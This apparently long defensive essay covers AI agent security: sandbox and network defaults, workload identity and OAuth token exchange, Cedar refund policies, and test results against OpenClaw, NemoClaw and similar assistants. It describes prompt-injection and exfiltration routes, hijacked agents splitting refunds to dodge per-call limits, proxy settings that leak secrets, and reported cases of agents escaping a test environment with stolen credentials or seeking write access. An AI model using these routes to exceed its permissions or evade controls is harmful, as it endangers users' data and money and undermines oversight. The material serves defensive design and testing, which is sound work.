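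Claude Managed Agents probably leaves network access open by default, though the evidence is less direct. Anthropic's setup page describes a "limited" mode, which blocks every destination the builder hasn't listed, and an "unrestricted" mode, which blocks only those on a general safety blocklist. The page doesn't specify which applies if the builder chooses neither. Anthropic's API reference, *Environments*, lists the setting as optional. *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of personal notes on Anthropic's documentation, records that a request without the setting gets unrestricted access. This matches what Pluto Security found in April 2026, although Anthropic could have changed the default since.

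Anthropic recommends the limited mode unless an agent must visit sites that nobody can list in advance. It has also changed the first code example on the page from unrestricted to limited access. This change may matter as much as the formal default if builders copy examples as readily as the students in Bonn did.

The new example also turns on a preset list of sites for downloading software, including GitHub and GitLab. Anyone can open an account on these sites, so a script that carries an attacker's key might be able to upload stolen files there, much as Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. An agent that installs no software doesn't need this list.

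Pluto Security's testers tried to get around the limited mode by removing the proxy settings, connecting directly and requesting an internal address that often exposes cloud credentials. Every attempt failed. But in a second article, Pluto Security reports that the service had added six hosts for Anthropic's infrastructure to the builder's list. A company that has to document where its data can go would need to know about them.

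Tools that run outside the sandbox need their own limits. Claude's web search and page-fetching tools run on Anthropic's servers, and the address of a fetched page can carry stolen data. In the limited mode, the builder's list covers these tools too. If the builder moves the sandbox to their own infrastructure, the list no longer covers them, and the builder has to restrict them separately. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces this option as a public beta. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes one version, in which Anthropic runs the harness while the customer runs the microVM and decides what it can reach.

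A fixed list of destinations also doesn't change based on what the agent has just read. Strands Box keeps a shared history of the agent's actions, so a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has opened a file of customer data. This works whether the agent opened the file with a shell command or a Python script. It doesn't work for files that the builder has made directly available to the agent, because the history doesn't record those reads.

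### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues tested how much difference such controls make. They chose four open-source assistants that run on a user's own computer and can install extra abilities, called skills, from strangers. OpenClaw is the most popular of the four, IronClaw is designed for security, and Nanobot is designed to have a small code base. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a container that restricts its access to files and the network.

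The researchers ran each assistant in a virtual machine, reset before every test, and monitored the kernel to see what happened. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts. They used the recommended settings, which for Nanobot meant turning on a sandbox that is off by default. The table shows how many attacks succeeded. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, usually because the assistant lacked the targeted feature.

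| Target of the attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and downloaded programs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Host files, secrets and settings | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Messages and web access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks on the host's files, secrets and settings succeeded. Only two of the fifteen attacks on the other three assistants succeeded, and Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes. Network filtering also helped NemoClaw, the only assistant that blocked access to an arbitrary web page.

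Eleven attacks still succeeded against NemoClaw. Its container protects the host from the assistant, but different users' conversations are all inside that same container. In all four assistants, one user could get the agent to reveal another user's secret. Isolating the whole assistant more strictly wouldn't prevent this. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate session store and workspace, as operating systems have long done, and keeping logs that the agent can add to but not rewrite.

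Prompt injection is harder to remove with established techniques. All four assistants put every tool's output into the same prompt, so text from one tool can influence how the agent uses the next. None of them limits each tool call to the information it needs, as Pirch and colleagues propose.

The study compares assistants that differ in many ways and doesn't test the same assistant with and without each control. It also deliberately leaves out hosted services, which tend to have tighter boundaries. Its results on the choice of model are mixed, although Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice hardly matters for many of the attacks. Replacing the original model, Qwen 3.5, with GPT-5.5 cut the number of successful attacks on OpenClaw from sixteen to five, but on IronClaw only from seven to six. The researchers had limited money for adapting their prompts to the new models, so a determined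 attacker would probably succeed with more than five attacks on OpenClaw. A team that relies on a cautious model to block attacks also has to repeat these tests whenever it changes models.

### Permitted tools

All four assistants also sent messages to strangers when an attacker asked them to. NemoClaw did this despite its network filter, because the messages went through the messaging service that the assistant needs for its normal work. Help Net Security similarly says that containers and microVMs limit which tools an agent can reach, but not how it uses those tools. The shop's refunds therefore need their own check, however strong the sandbox is.

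### Who should supply the boundary

Isolation passes all four tests. The agent must not be able to alter the boundary, nearly every application needs such a boundary, and a supplier can provide it without knowing what the agent is for. Mistakes are also hard to notice, because an agent does its job just as well in a weak sandbox as in a strong one. Even experts make such mistakes. In 2026, AI laboratories misconfigured environments where they were testing their models.

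The runtime is the best place for isolation. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes how AWS uses mathematical proofs to verify its hypervisor, which few builders could match. One flaw in a shared hypervisor could affect many customers, as Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about common mechanisms implies, but most builders would run a greater risk with their own sandbox. Runtimes that execute model-generated code should therefore use a microVM or a comparable boundary by default, and let builders opt out if, for example, they need graphics processors. Frameworks should keep the harness outside the sandbox by default and clearly warn developers when a local option offers less protection than a hosted one.

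For network access, the supplier should build the mechanism and block all destinations by default. The builder should write the list of exceptions, because only the builder knows which services the application needs, such as a shop's payment provider. Builders would be tempted to turn off blocking if they couldn't tell why a request failed. Anthropic's limited mode reports the blocked host and Strands Box reports the rule that blocked the request, so the builder can add one exception and leave the other restrictions in place. A research agent that has to read the open web still needs an unrestricted mode, but its builder should have to choose that mode explicitly and should keep confidential files out of the sandbox.

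The builder also has to decide who and what may share a sandbox. A runtime can create a new one for every session, but it can't distinguish colleagues working on the same project from customers who should never see each other's data. For the shop, a new sandbox for each email makes sense, because the agent rarely needs files from an earlier complaint.

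## Should identity and credential handling be built in?

Even in a good sandbox, the shop's agent has to log in to the order database and the payment provider. The quickest solution is to reuse an existing login, such as an employee's account or the payment key from the shop's website. The agent then works straight away, and problems appear only when the shop needs to treat the agent differently from everyone else who uses that login.

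### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Suppose the agent uses the same payment key as the website's checkout. The checkout has to take payments, so the agent can take them too. The payment provider's log shows every refund under one name, whether the agent, the checkout or a thief requested it. If the agent starts issuing strange refunds, the shop can stop it only by cancelling the key, which also stops customers from buying anything. The blog Barking Iguana notes in a study guide to AWS's agent services that any long-lived key in an agent's environment has these problems.

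An agent that uses an employee's login can access her mailbox and everything else she can see. The logs attribute the refunds it issues to her, and changing her password to stop the agent locks her out too.

Tracing gets harder with several agents. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes building a refund agent much like the shop's. Saboo and Dong observe that in most systems with several agents, all the agents share one pool of database connections, so nothing proves which agent wrote a record. They give each agent its own signing key, kept in hardware that never releases it, and the database checks the signature before it accepts a refund. If someone later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches. But if a customer tricks an agent into issuing a $10,000 refund, the agent will sign that too,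 so Saboo and Dong check amounts separately.

### The agent's identity and the user's authority

A workload identity belongs to one running program, and the platform that runs the program confirms it. TrueFoundry's *Agent Governance with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes how this works with SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE verifies where the agent is running, issues it a short-lived identity document, and replaces that document automatically. The agent never holds a permanent secret that someone could copy from a configuration file. Google's version gives each agent a unique SPIFFE name and a certificate that lasts 24 hours, according to Google Cloud.

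This identity proves which agent is calling, but not what the agent may do for a particular person. NHIMG, a group that writes about software identities, argues that the two controls should stay separate.

In AWS's *Supported authentication patterns*, an agent that collects company data on a schedule acts as itself, with rights an administrator set in advance, while an agent that answers questions about employee benefits acts for whoever is asking. When an employee requests her benefits summary, the HR application receives her identity with the request and returns only the records she could open herself.

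An agent that serves many people needs to present both its own identity and the user's. *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE, explains the problems with using only one. If every call uses the agent's own identity, an HR application has to trust the agent completely and can't record which user made the request. If the agent forwards a user's login unchanged, every tool that receives it becomes a potential confused deputy.

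Customers' emails don't fit this pattern, because the sender hasn't signed in and anyone can forge an address. The shop's agent therefore has to handle them under its own identity, or with authority from an employee responsible for refunds. If the agent also answers signed-in customers in a chat window, it can look up each customer's orders using that customer's access rights.

### A delegation from start to finish

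Most services let an application act for a user through a standard called OAuth 2.0. The user approves certain rights, and an authorization server issues an access token, a short string of text that the application sends with each request. An ordinary token is a bearer token, meaning any program with a copy can use it.

Suppose the manager of the shop's support team signs in and allows the agent to look up orders and issue refunds of up to €100. OAuth usually describes rights with short labels, which have no natural place for an amount. The shop can invent a label such as "refund-up-to-100", or use RFC 9396, an internet standard that extends OAuth to describe rights in more detail. Either way, the token only carries the limit, and the refund service has to enforce it.

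To call the refund service, the agent uses token exchange (RFC 8693). It sends the authorization server the manager's token, proof of its own workload identity and the refund service's name. The server checks these and returns a new token that names the manager as the subject and the agent as the actor.

The refund agent then asks a sub-agent whether this customer has complained before. The sub-agent needs to read orders for a few minutes but doesn't need to issue refunds. So the refund agent first obtains a token that covers only order lookup and passes it to the sub-agent. The sub-agent exchanges that token, along with proof of its own identity, for one that the order service accepts for five minutes.

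| | Manager's grant | Refund agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Current actor | None | Refund agent | Sub-agent |
| Rights | Order lookup, refunds up to €100 | Refunds up to €100 | Order lookup |
| Accepted by | Authorization server, for exchange | Refund service | Order service |
| Lifetime | One hour | One hour | Five minutes |

The refund agent has to narrow the token's rights before passing it to the sub-agent. If it forwards a token with refund rights and leaves the narrowing to the sub-agent, a hijacked sub-agent can request refund rights instead. RFC 8693 lets a program request fewer rights, but the rights granted depend on the authorization server's policy, so the shop also has to make sure the server refuses any exchange that adds rights.

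This method could have stopped the emailed payment request that one agent forwarded to a finance agent, because the authority delegated with the request would have been read-only. But the payment service would have to require the delegated token. Otherwise, the finance agent could still pay under its own identity.

Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* explains that each exchange also adds an "actor" entry for the new agent to the token, with the earlier entries nested inside it. An investigator can then see that the sub-agent acted for the refund agent, which acted for the manager. Under RFC 8693, the nested entries are for information only, and services must base access decisions on the subject and the current actor.

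Some companies already work this way. According to Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, Uber published a design in May 2026 in which every call from one agent to another involves a token exchange that narrows the rights and records who is acting for whom. *One Chat, Three Specialists, Zero Standing Privileges* (Graham, 2026) describes a laboratory system at IBM that creates a database credential within a minute of its use and lets it expire less than five minutes later. Oleria sells identity software and Graham works on IBM's, so neither account is independent evidence that the method prevents attacks.

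### What a thief can do with a stolen token

If an attacker finds the sub-agent's token in a log file, they can't use it to pay out money, because the token has been narrowed. Without the narrowing, they could issue refunds of up to €100 each, and the token wouldn't limit how many.

The attacker may also try the token at other services. RFC 8707 lets a program name the server it wants a token for, and the authorization server writes that name into the token. Every other server should then reject the token. This also protects the shop from a dishonest tool supplier, who receives tokens legitimately but might try to use them elsewhere. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, applies the same kind of check during a token exchange. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* says that Entra rejects a user's token unless it is addressed to the agent's own application.

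Binding makes the token useless without a private key that the agent keeps. With mutual TLS, the agent and the server both prove who they are with certificates when they connect, and the token works only with the agent's certificate. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent signs a proof for each request, and the server checks that the signing key matches the one recorded in the token. Google uses both methods. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a token taken outside the agent's runtime produces an error by default. Builders can turn this protection off to let agents share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

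| Safeguard on the sub-agent's token | Thief's options without it | Thief's options with it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rights | Read orders and issue refunds | Read orders |
| Restriction to one server | Try every service that trusts the shop's authorization server | Use the order service |
| Binding to a key | Use the token from any computer | Use it only with the agent's private key |
| Five-minute expiry | Continue until someone notices | Continue for at most five minutes |
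| Revocation | Continue until the token expires | Continue until the shop revokes the token |

Revoking a token may not stop an agent from using it. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the authorization server, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. Under RFC 8693, cancelling the manager's grant also doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that agents have already obtained from it. This hardly matters for tokens that last five minutes, but it matters a great deal for refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens while the user is away. Microsoft supports refresh tokens for agents' background work, so a shop that wants to stop such an agent has to revoke the refresh token too.

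A hijacked agent is harder to stop than a thief with a copied token. Binding the token to a private key and restricting it to one server don't help, because the attacker's instructions run where the key is and the agent calls the right server from the right machine. Narrow rights and a short token lifetime still limit the damage, though a compromised sub-agent could read many orders in five minutes.

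### Secrets that stay outside the sandbox

Many services don't support any of this and accept only a fixed key. If the shop's payment provider is one of them, anyone who gets the key can use it from anywhere until the shop replaces it. The best protection is to keep the key where the agent's code can't read it.

OpenAI's documentation for hosted agents describes one way to keep keys out of the sandbox. The builder stores the real key in a vault, a separate encrypted store. The sandbox contains an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) with a meaningless placeholder. When a script sends a request to an approved host, a network proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key. A script that prints all its environment variables therefore reveals the placeholder, not the key.

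Claude Managed Agents works similarly. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that a proxy fetches credentials from the vault and decrypts them only when a request needs them. Builders who run the sandbox elsewhere need an equivalent there. For example, Anthropic says the firewall in Vercel's sandbox adds credentials at the network boundary.

A hijacked agent can still misuse the connection. It can send the payment provider a refund request with the placeholder, the proxy adds the key as it would for any request, and the provider pays. The attacker can act only through the running agent and can't steal the key for later use. The shop can end the attack by stopping the agent, without replacing a key that other programs need, but this doesn't undo refunds already paid.

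The proxy's settings can undo the protection. Anthropic lets the builder choose which hosts the proxy inserts a secret for. Under the "unrestricted" setting, the proxy inserts it for every host that the session's network rules allow. If those rules are also open, a malicious script could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would put the real key into the request. A builder should limit each secret to the one host that needs it, regardless of the sandbox's network rules. A key can also leak if an approved service repeats the request's headers in its reply and the proxy doesn't remove them.

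Some proxies also check what a request does. OpenShell, an open-source runtime from Nvidia, can let an agent read from a service but block it from writing through the same connection. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports a test in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. Nvidia ran the test itself, with twelve sessions, so the result shows that a fixed check can catch a model's mistake but doesn't measure how often such a check would fail.

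With AWS's vault, the builder's code instead asks AgentCore Identity for access to a service and receives a limited token. The long-term secret stays in the vault, but the token is in the agent's environment. AWS also gives each agent temporary credentials for AWS itself. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code inside the virtual machine can read them by calling a local address. A vault for other services' keys doesn't protect these temporary credentials, so the builder has to keep the permissions of the agent's AWS role narrow. AWS says the permissions its command-line tool generates are too broad for production.

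### What suppliers switch on

AWS and Microsoft completed major parts of their identity services in spring 2026, though the defaults vary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced general availability on 30 April. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID followed a day later, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026).

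| Mechanism | What builders get by default | Use outside the supplier's platform |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Identity | An identity for each agent deployed on AgentCore Runtime | Yes, after manual registration |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An identity for agents in Foundry, shared within a project until publication | Yes, through an extra program or an agreement to trust another cloud's identities |
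| Google Agent Identity | Nothing on Agent Runtime until the builder requests an identity, which then has bound tokens | Only Google services issue it, but agents can use it to obtain credentials for outside tools |
| Claude Managed Agents vaults | A vault service, which the builder has to fill | Yes, for credentials to outside services |
| MCP authorization | Nothing, because the standard makes it optional | Yes, in any cloud |

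AWS creates an identity automatically when a builder deploys an agent, as AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains. For the agent to act for a user, an administrator also has to connect the outside application and choose the type of token exchange. A developer can then request tokens without writing the exchange.

AWS says in its glossary that its vault releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that obtained it. That protection depends on knowing who the user is. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* describes two ways to identify the user. One checks the signature, issuer and expiry of the user's token. The other accepts a plain-text user identifier without verifying it, which AWS recommends only for development or where another system has already identified the user. The shop's server shouldn't accept this user identifier from a customer's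 browser, just as it shouldn't accept a session identifier from there.

Microsoft's agent platform, Foundry, also creates identities automatically, but all unpublished agents in a project share one. Microsoft says this is because agents in development usually need the same access, but warns that a shared identity has a "broader blast radius". If the shop tests its refund agent and a finance agent in the same project, it will have the same problems as with the shared key. Publishing an agent gives it a separate identity with none of the old permissions, so the builder has to grant them again. This is inconvenient, but it follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

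Entra creates each agent's identity from a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for all agents of one kind. According to Microsoft, disabling the blueprint shuts down every agent created from it. But the security company Compass Security (2026) points out that stolen blueprint credentials may affect all of those agents too. Microsoft recommends a type of credential that leaves no stored secret to steal, and Foundry uses it.

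Entra gives agents separate identities, but Microsoft acknowledges that its audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, so an investigator tracing an action has to look up each identifier. Google's logs show both the agent's and the user's identities when an agent acts for a user, provided the customer has enabled logging. According to Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation, Entra's access rules for agents don't apply when an agent acts for a user, because Entra treats the user as the subject. A company that uses these rules to block risky agents could easily overlook that it needs separate rules for users to cover those calls.

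Google's agents start with a few basic permissions, such as access to their own logs, sessions and models, and the builder grants the rest. Deleting an agent leaves its permissions behind as inactive entries. A replacement agent gets a new identity even if it has the same name and code, so it can't inherit those permissions by accident. The builder still has to remove the old entries to keep the permission list readable.

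MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between an agent and a tool. According to Oleria, they specify how an agent finds the right authorization server and requests a narrow token. Since June 2025, the specification has also required clients to name the intended server through RFC 8707, and servers to reject tokens meant for others, so that a token doesn't work at several servers. A tool server may not forward the agent's token to another service. These rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. A tool that runs on the user's own computer normally takes its credentials from its environment, so it needs the kind of protection a proxy offers.

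Frameworks do little of this themselves. But a framework can lose the user's identity between the incoming request and the tool call, and then even a good identity service can identify only the agent as the caller. The later discussion of defaults covers the measured gaps in frameworks' authorization.

### Beyond the supplier's border

Descope objects that a cloud provider's identities work best inside that provider's cloud. Agents outside AWS can register with AgentCore Identity, but they still need AWS credentials to use it. Descope raises a similar objection to Google, whose customers have to manage agent identities from Google Cloud. Microsoft partly confirms the point for its own product, where every agent identity is "single-tenant", meaning it belongs to one organisation's directory. An agent that works with a supplier's or a customer's systems therefore needs some other arrangement.

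Descope, which sells a competing identity service, concedes that only Microsoft can register an agent in a customer's directory at the moment Foundry creates it, because Microsoft runs the platform. This is a strong argument for letting the runtime issue the identity, since a separate product has to discover agents after they are created and may miss some.

SPIFFE addresses part of the objection. Its names and certificates have a standard form, so a service in one cloud can verify an agent from another if it trusts the authority that issued the agent's certificate. Google's use of SPIFFE makes this possible in principle, but a standard name doesn't give the agent any permissions. The company running the service still has to decide whether to trust the issuer and what to let the agent do.

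Clouds can also accept each other's identities without SPIFFE, through what is called federation. Microsoft publishes instructions for agents on AWS, Google Cloud and the automation platform n8n, though Entra Agent ID requires a licence for the users involved (Microsoft lists Agent 365 and Microsoft 365 E7). However, Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* notes that any process on a Google virtual machine can obtain the machine's identity token. Two agents on that machine would therefore look the same to Microsoft's service, even if the builder had set up the connection carefully.

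Token exchange has its own incompatibilities. agentgateway (2026), an open-source gateway for agent traffic, supports three versions of it because Entra doesn't use RFC 8693 and has its own variant of another standard. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), an internet draft, proposes a common way to represent agents in tokens, including across organisations. In its example, Alice's agent books a business trip through an outside company. Her employer's identity service first gives the agent a signed statement that it can present to the booking company's authorization server. Because this is still a draft, a builder can't assume that an outside company supports it.

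Builders who want one identity provider across several clouds can already use an independent company such as Okta, but they then have to manage a secret that a cloud runtime would have managed for them. Okta displays an agent's private key once and keeps no copy, so the builder has to store it securely.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how companies can identify and authorise agents with existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. The paper is a request for comments and creates no requirements. NIST started from standards that ordinary software already uses, and the cloud services build on much the same set.

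### Who should supply identity

Issuing and checking identities passes all four tests. An agent that could write its own identity could pose as any other, so the mechanism has to be outside its reach. Almost every agent needs an identity, and a runtime can issue it without knowing what the agent does. Mistakes are hard to notice because an agent with a shared key or an overly broad token still works normally. Builders also gain little by writing the credential exchange themselves, which Microsoft calls "complex and error-prone".

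Runtimes should therefore give every agent a separate identity by default, including agents in development. Tokens should expire within minutes, work at only one server and require the agent's key wherever the receiving service supports this. For services that accept only fixed keys, the runtime should supply a vault and a proxy, and the proxy should insert a secret only after the builder has named a host that may receive it. These features should use open formats so that a builder can connect an existing identity provider or move the agent to another cloud.

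Frameworks have a smaller task. They should pass the verified user's identity from the incoming request to every tool call, and request a token with narrower permissions whenever one agent calls another. They shouldn't store secrets, because they run in the same process as the agent's own code.

Deciding what access to grant fails two of the tests, because the right access differs from one application to the next and nobody can choose it without knowing what the agent is for. The builder has to choose whether the agent acts as itself or for a user, verify that user, and remove the agent's rights when the agent is retired. A new identity should have no access to business data until the builder grants some. In the shop, the builder would grant order lookup to the sub-agent and refunds of up to €100 to the refund agent. Any refund-only payment key the provider offers should be stored in the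 vault. Whether a particular €90 refund is justified depends on details of the order that no token contains.

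## Should tool permissions, approvals and records be built in?

A €90 refund can be right for one order and wrong for another, so each call has to be checked when the agent makes it. The check needs an enforcement point and a policy, which can come from different parties.

IronCurtain, an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos, shows one way to divide security rules between those built in and those left to users. According to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), every tool call goes to a separate trusted process, which allows it, refuses it or asks a person. Provos built in the rules that suit everyone. The agent can never touch its own policy or audit logs, and the process rejects any tool it doesn't recognise. Users describe the rest in plain English, and a model translates their descriptions into fixed rules. Provos calls the project an early research effort.

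### Where to stop a call

The closest place to the agent for a permission check is a hook, a function that the framework runs before each tool call. HackerNoon's *Authorization Belongs Inside the OpenClaw Agent Loop (Not at the Edge)* demonstrates a hook that sends every call to Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. If Cedar denies the call, the agent receives the reason, sometimes with a hint about what would be allowed, and can plan again. In the shop, an agent that learns of a €100 limit can pass a larger claim to an employee instead of repeating the request.

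The HackerNoon article argues that authorization belongs inside the agent's loop because an agent's reasons for acting change as it replans, and a role assigned in advance can't reflect those changes. This is a good argument for checking every call, but a weaker one for checking inside the agent's own process, since a separate service can also check each call and return a reason. A hook has more information about the agent's plan, but the model wrote that plan, so a hijacked model can give a harmless-sounding purpose for a harmful call.

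Code that runs alongside a hook can also change, stop or bypass it. Microsoft found a simpler gap in one of its own agents. When the hook blocked an action in one tool, the agent could still perform it through another channel that didn't call the hook.

A gateway is a separate service between the agent and its tools. The agent's code can't rewrite it, and it works with any framework. But it only checks the calls that pass through it. If the shop's sandbox can connect directly to the payment provider and holds a working key, a script can skip the gateway, so the gateway also needs network limits and careful credential handling. A tool can also change after the builder approves it. Microsoft had a case in which an MCP server silently expanded what it offered, and the protocol had no way to detect this.

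The last place to stop a call is the tool's own server. The shop's refund service can look up the order and refuse a bad request, however the request arrived. The AWS gateway uses one set of permissions for all the tools behind it, so AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends passing the user's identity to each service, which then applies that user's limits. An attacker can get around the refund service only by finding another tool with the same effect, such as one that issues gift vouchers. But a builder can't add checks to a server that another company runs, so a gateway may be the only option there.

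### A refund rule in Cedar

AWS's AgentCore Gateway can apply Cedar rules through a feature called Policy. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the builder writes a rule that permits refunds below $1,000. In the test, the gateway allows a refund of $500 and refuses one of $2,000.

The shop needs a stricter rule. Suppose a customer has signed in to its chat window and reports broken glasses. The agent may issue a refund if the order belongs to that customer and the amount is at most $100 (in dollars, to match AWS's examples). In simplified Cedar, the rule looks like this:

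```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource == Gateway::"shop"
)
when {
  context.order_owner == principal.customer_id &&
  context.amount <= 100
};
```

The part in round brackets specifies who may act, what they may do and through which gateway. The part after "when" adds the two conditions, and both must hold.

If a hijacked agent requests a $5,000 refund, the amount fails the second condition. No other rule permits the call, so Cedar denies it by default. But the agent can request sixty refunds of $90 for the same order. Each one meets both conditions, so the shop pays out $5,400, more than the blocked refund.

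The rule has no memory. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the result depends only on the caller, the action, the gateway and the data that comes with the request. To limit the total, the shop has to include the total in that data and add a third condition:

```
context.refunded_today + context.amount <= 200
```

With this limit, the first two refunds bring the total to $180. The third would bring it to $270, so Cedar refuses it and every later one that day.

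| Request | Limit of $100 per refund | With a daily limit of $200 per customer |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $5,000 | Refused | Refused |
| Sixty refunds of $90 | All allowed, $5,400 in total | Two allowed, $180 in total |

The new condition is easy to write, but the figure it uses must come from a trusted source. According to AWS, conditions can refer to the tool's parameters and to data in the user's login token. The agent fills in the parameters, so if the total were one of them, a hijacked agent could set it to zero. It could also name the signed-in customer as the owner of someone else's order. Falsifying the refund amount wouldn't help it, because the refund service pays whatever amount is in the call.

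The shop's own code therefore has to look up the order's owner and add up the earlier refunds. The refund service is a natural place for this, since it has both records. The service also has to check the total and record the new refund in a single step. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests against the same $90 total and approve both.

Products that limit the number of calls solve only part of this problem. PolicyLayer's proxy can limit a tool to, for example, ten calls a minute in each agent session. At $90 per refund, that still allows $900 a minute, and an attacker who can open a new session probably gets a new allowance. A useful limit for the shop would cap the total amount refunded to each customer across sessions.

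### Who writes the rule

AWS's examples set the refund limit at $500 or $1,000, and Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses $200. Any of these limits could be right for some business. AWS can't determine whether the shop should allow $200 a day, exempt its wholesale customers or refuse all refunds after 30 days, because that depends on the shop's prices, contracts and experience of fraud.

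The enforcement point passes all four tests. The agent must not be able to alter it, nearly every application needs one, it works without knowledge of the business, and a missing check is hard to notice because the agent handles honest requests just as well without it. The agent must not be able to alter the policy either, and an overly permissive one is hard to notice. But the policy differs between applications and requires knowledge of the business. The supplier should therefore build the enforcement point, and the application builder should write the policy.

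AgentCore largely follows this division. Before AWS added Policy, builders who wanted such a check had to program it themselves, according to Classmethod. Now they create a policy engine, attach it to a gateway in "enforce" mode and write a rule. By default, the engine refuses anything the rule doesn't allow, but only once the builder has attached it. AWS's tutorial turns off the gateway's check on who is calling, "for simplicity". It tells builders to use one in production, but some will probably copy the tutorial and forget to turn the check on.

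Suppliers can help builders write these rules. AWS can draft a Cedar rule from a plain-English sentence, and by default it rejects rules that fail its automated checks. But these checks can't tell whether a rule does what the builder meant. In one AWS example, the requirement is that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule refuses a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless and a customer would soon report it, but customers wouldn't complain about a rule that allowed too much.

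*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system called AgentSpec, whose automatically generated rules covered about 71% of the constraints they should have covered. The paper also warns about policies that exist only as text for the model to read, such as the instruction files that many coding agents use. Only the model enforces these files, and an attacker may have hijacked it.

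A person who knows the business should therefore review every rule, including generated ones. Nvidia's *What is the best way to enforce and audit AI agent permissions* recommends keeping the policy in files beside the application's code, so that a change to the agent's permissions goes through the same review as any other change. The shop's accountant could then approve a new refund limit without reading the agent's code.

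### Nvidia's test of OpenShell

OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime, enforces its policy through a supervisor outside the agent's sandbox. According to Nvidia, the supervisor checks outgoing requests against the policy. An agent whose request is refused can propose a change to the policy, but the user has to approve it.

In September 2026 Nvidia made OpenShell part of its Open Agent Safety Platform. Biometric Update describes Nvidia's test of whether an AI reviewer could judge proposed policy changes. The reviewer made 416 decisions in 12 sessions totaling nine hours. It wrongly approved one malformed proposal, but OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before any agent could write to the protected repository.

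One mistake in 416 decisions is a rate of 0.24%. If the decisions were independent and equally difficult, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 1.3%. But the decisions came from only twelve sessions, and an agent that fails with one proposal may try a similar one next. The rate also depends on how many proposals involved forbidden access. If only 20 of the 416 did, the reviewer missed one in twenty of them.

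The test provides even less evidence about the runtime, which had only one bad approval to catch. The runtime may have rejected that policy because it was malformed, and a well-formed version might have passed. No forbidden write occurred in twelve sessions, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A system that failed in one session out of five would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all twelve.

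A test of this size can show that the design works and that a fixed check can be useful after a model's review, but it can't establish a failure rate or support claims about quite different attacks. Yet Nvidia told Reuters that the platform could have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in that case and combined several vulnerabilities with stolen credentials. A test in which agents spent nine hours trying to get write access to a single repository provides little evidence about such an attack.

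It also matters which part of the system stopped an attack. ConstantX's *Decision Coverage Report* (2026) describes 114 attack runs against an early version of NemoClaw, the assistant that runs inside OpenShell. All 114 failed, but the testers saw no sign that the advertised enforcement layers had acted. Either the model refused or the operating system blocked the action silently. We can therefore learn little from the result about what would happen with a model that is easier to trick. Pirch and colleagues used different methods, and 11 of their 16 attacks on NemoClaw succeeded.

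A more informative test would exclude the model's judgment, as Mellafe Zuvic did with LangChain. A script would send thousands of forbidden calls by every available route, and the testers would count how many got through. An outside laboratory could run this test cheaply because OpenShell's code is public.

One of two further safeguards Nvidia has added is a policy prover, which uses formal logic to work out what a policy permits. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) applies this method to permission changes for long-running agents. Once someone has specified which repositories to protect, a policy prover can check whether any combination of rules would let an agent write to them.

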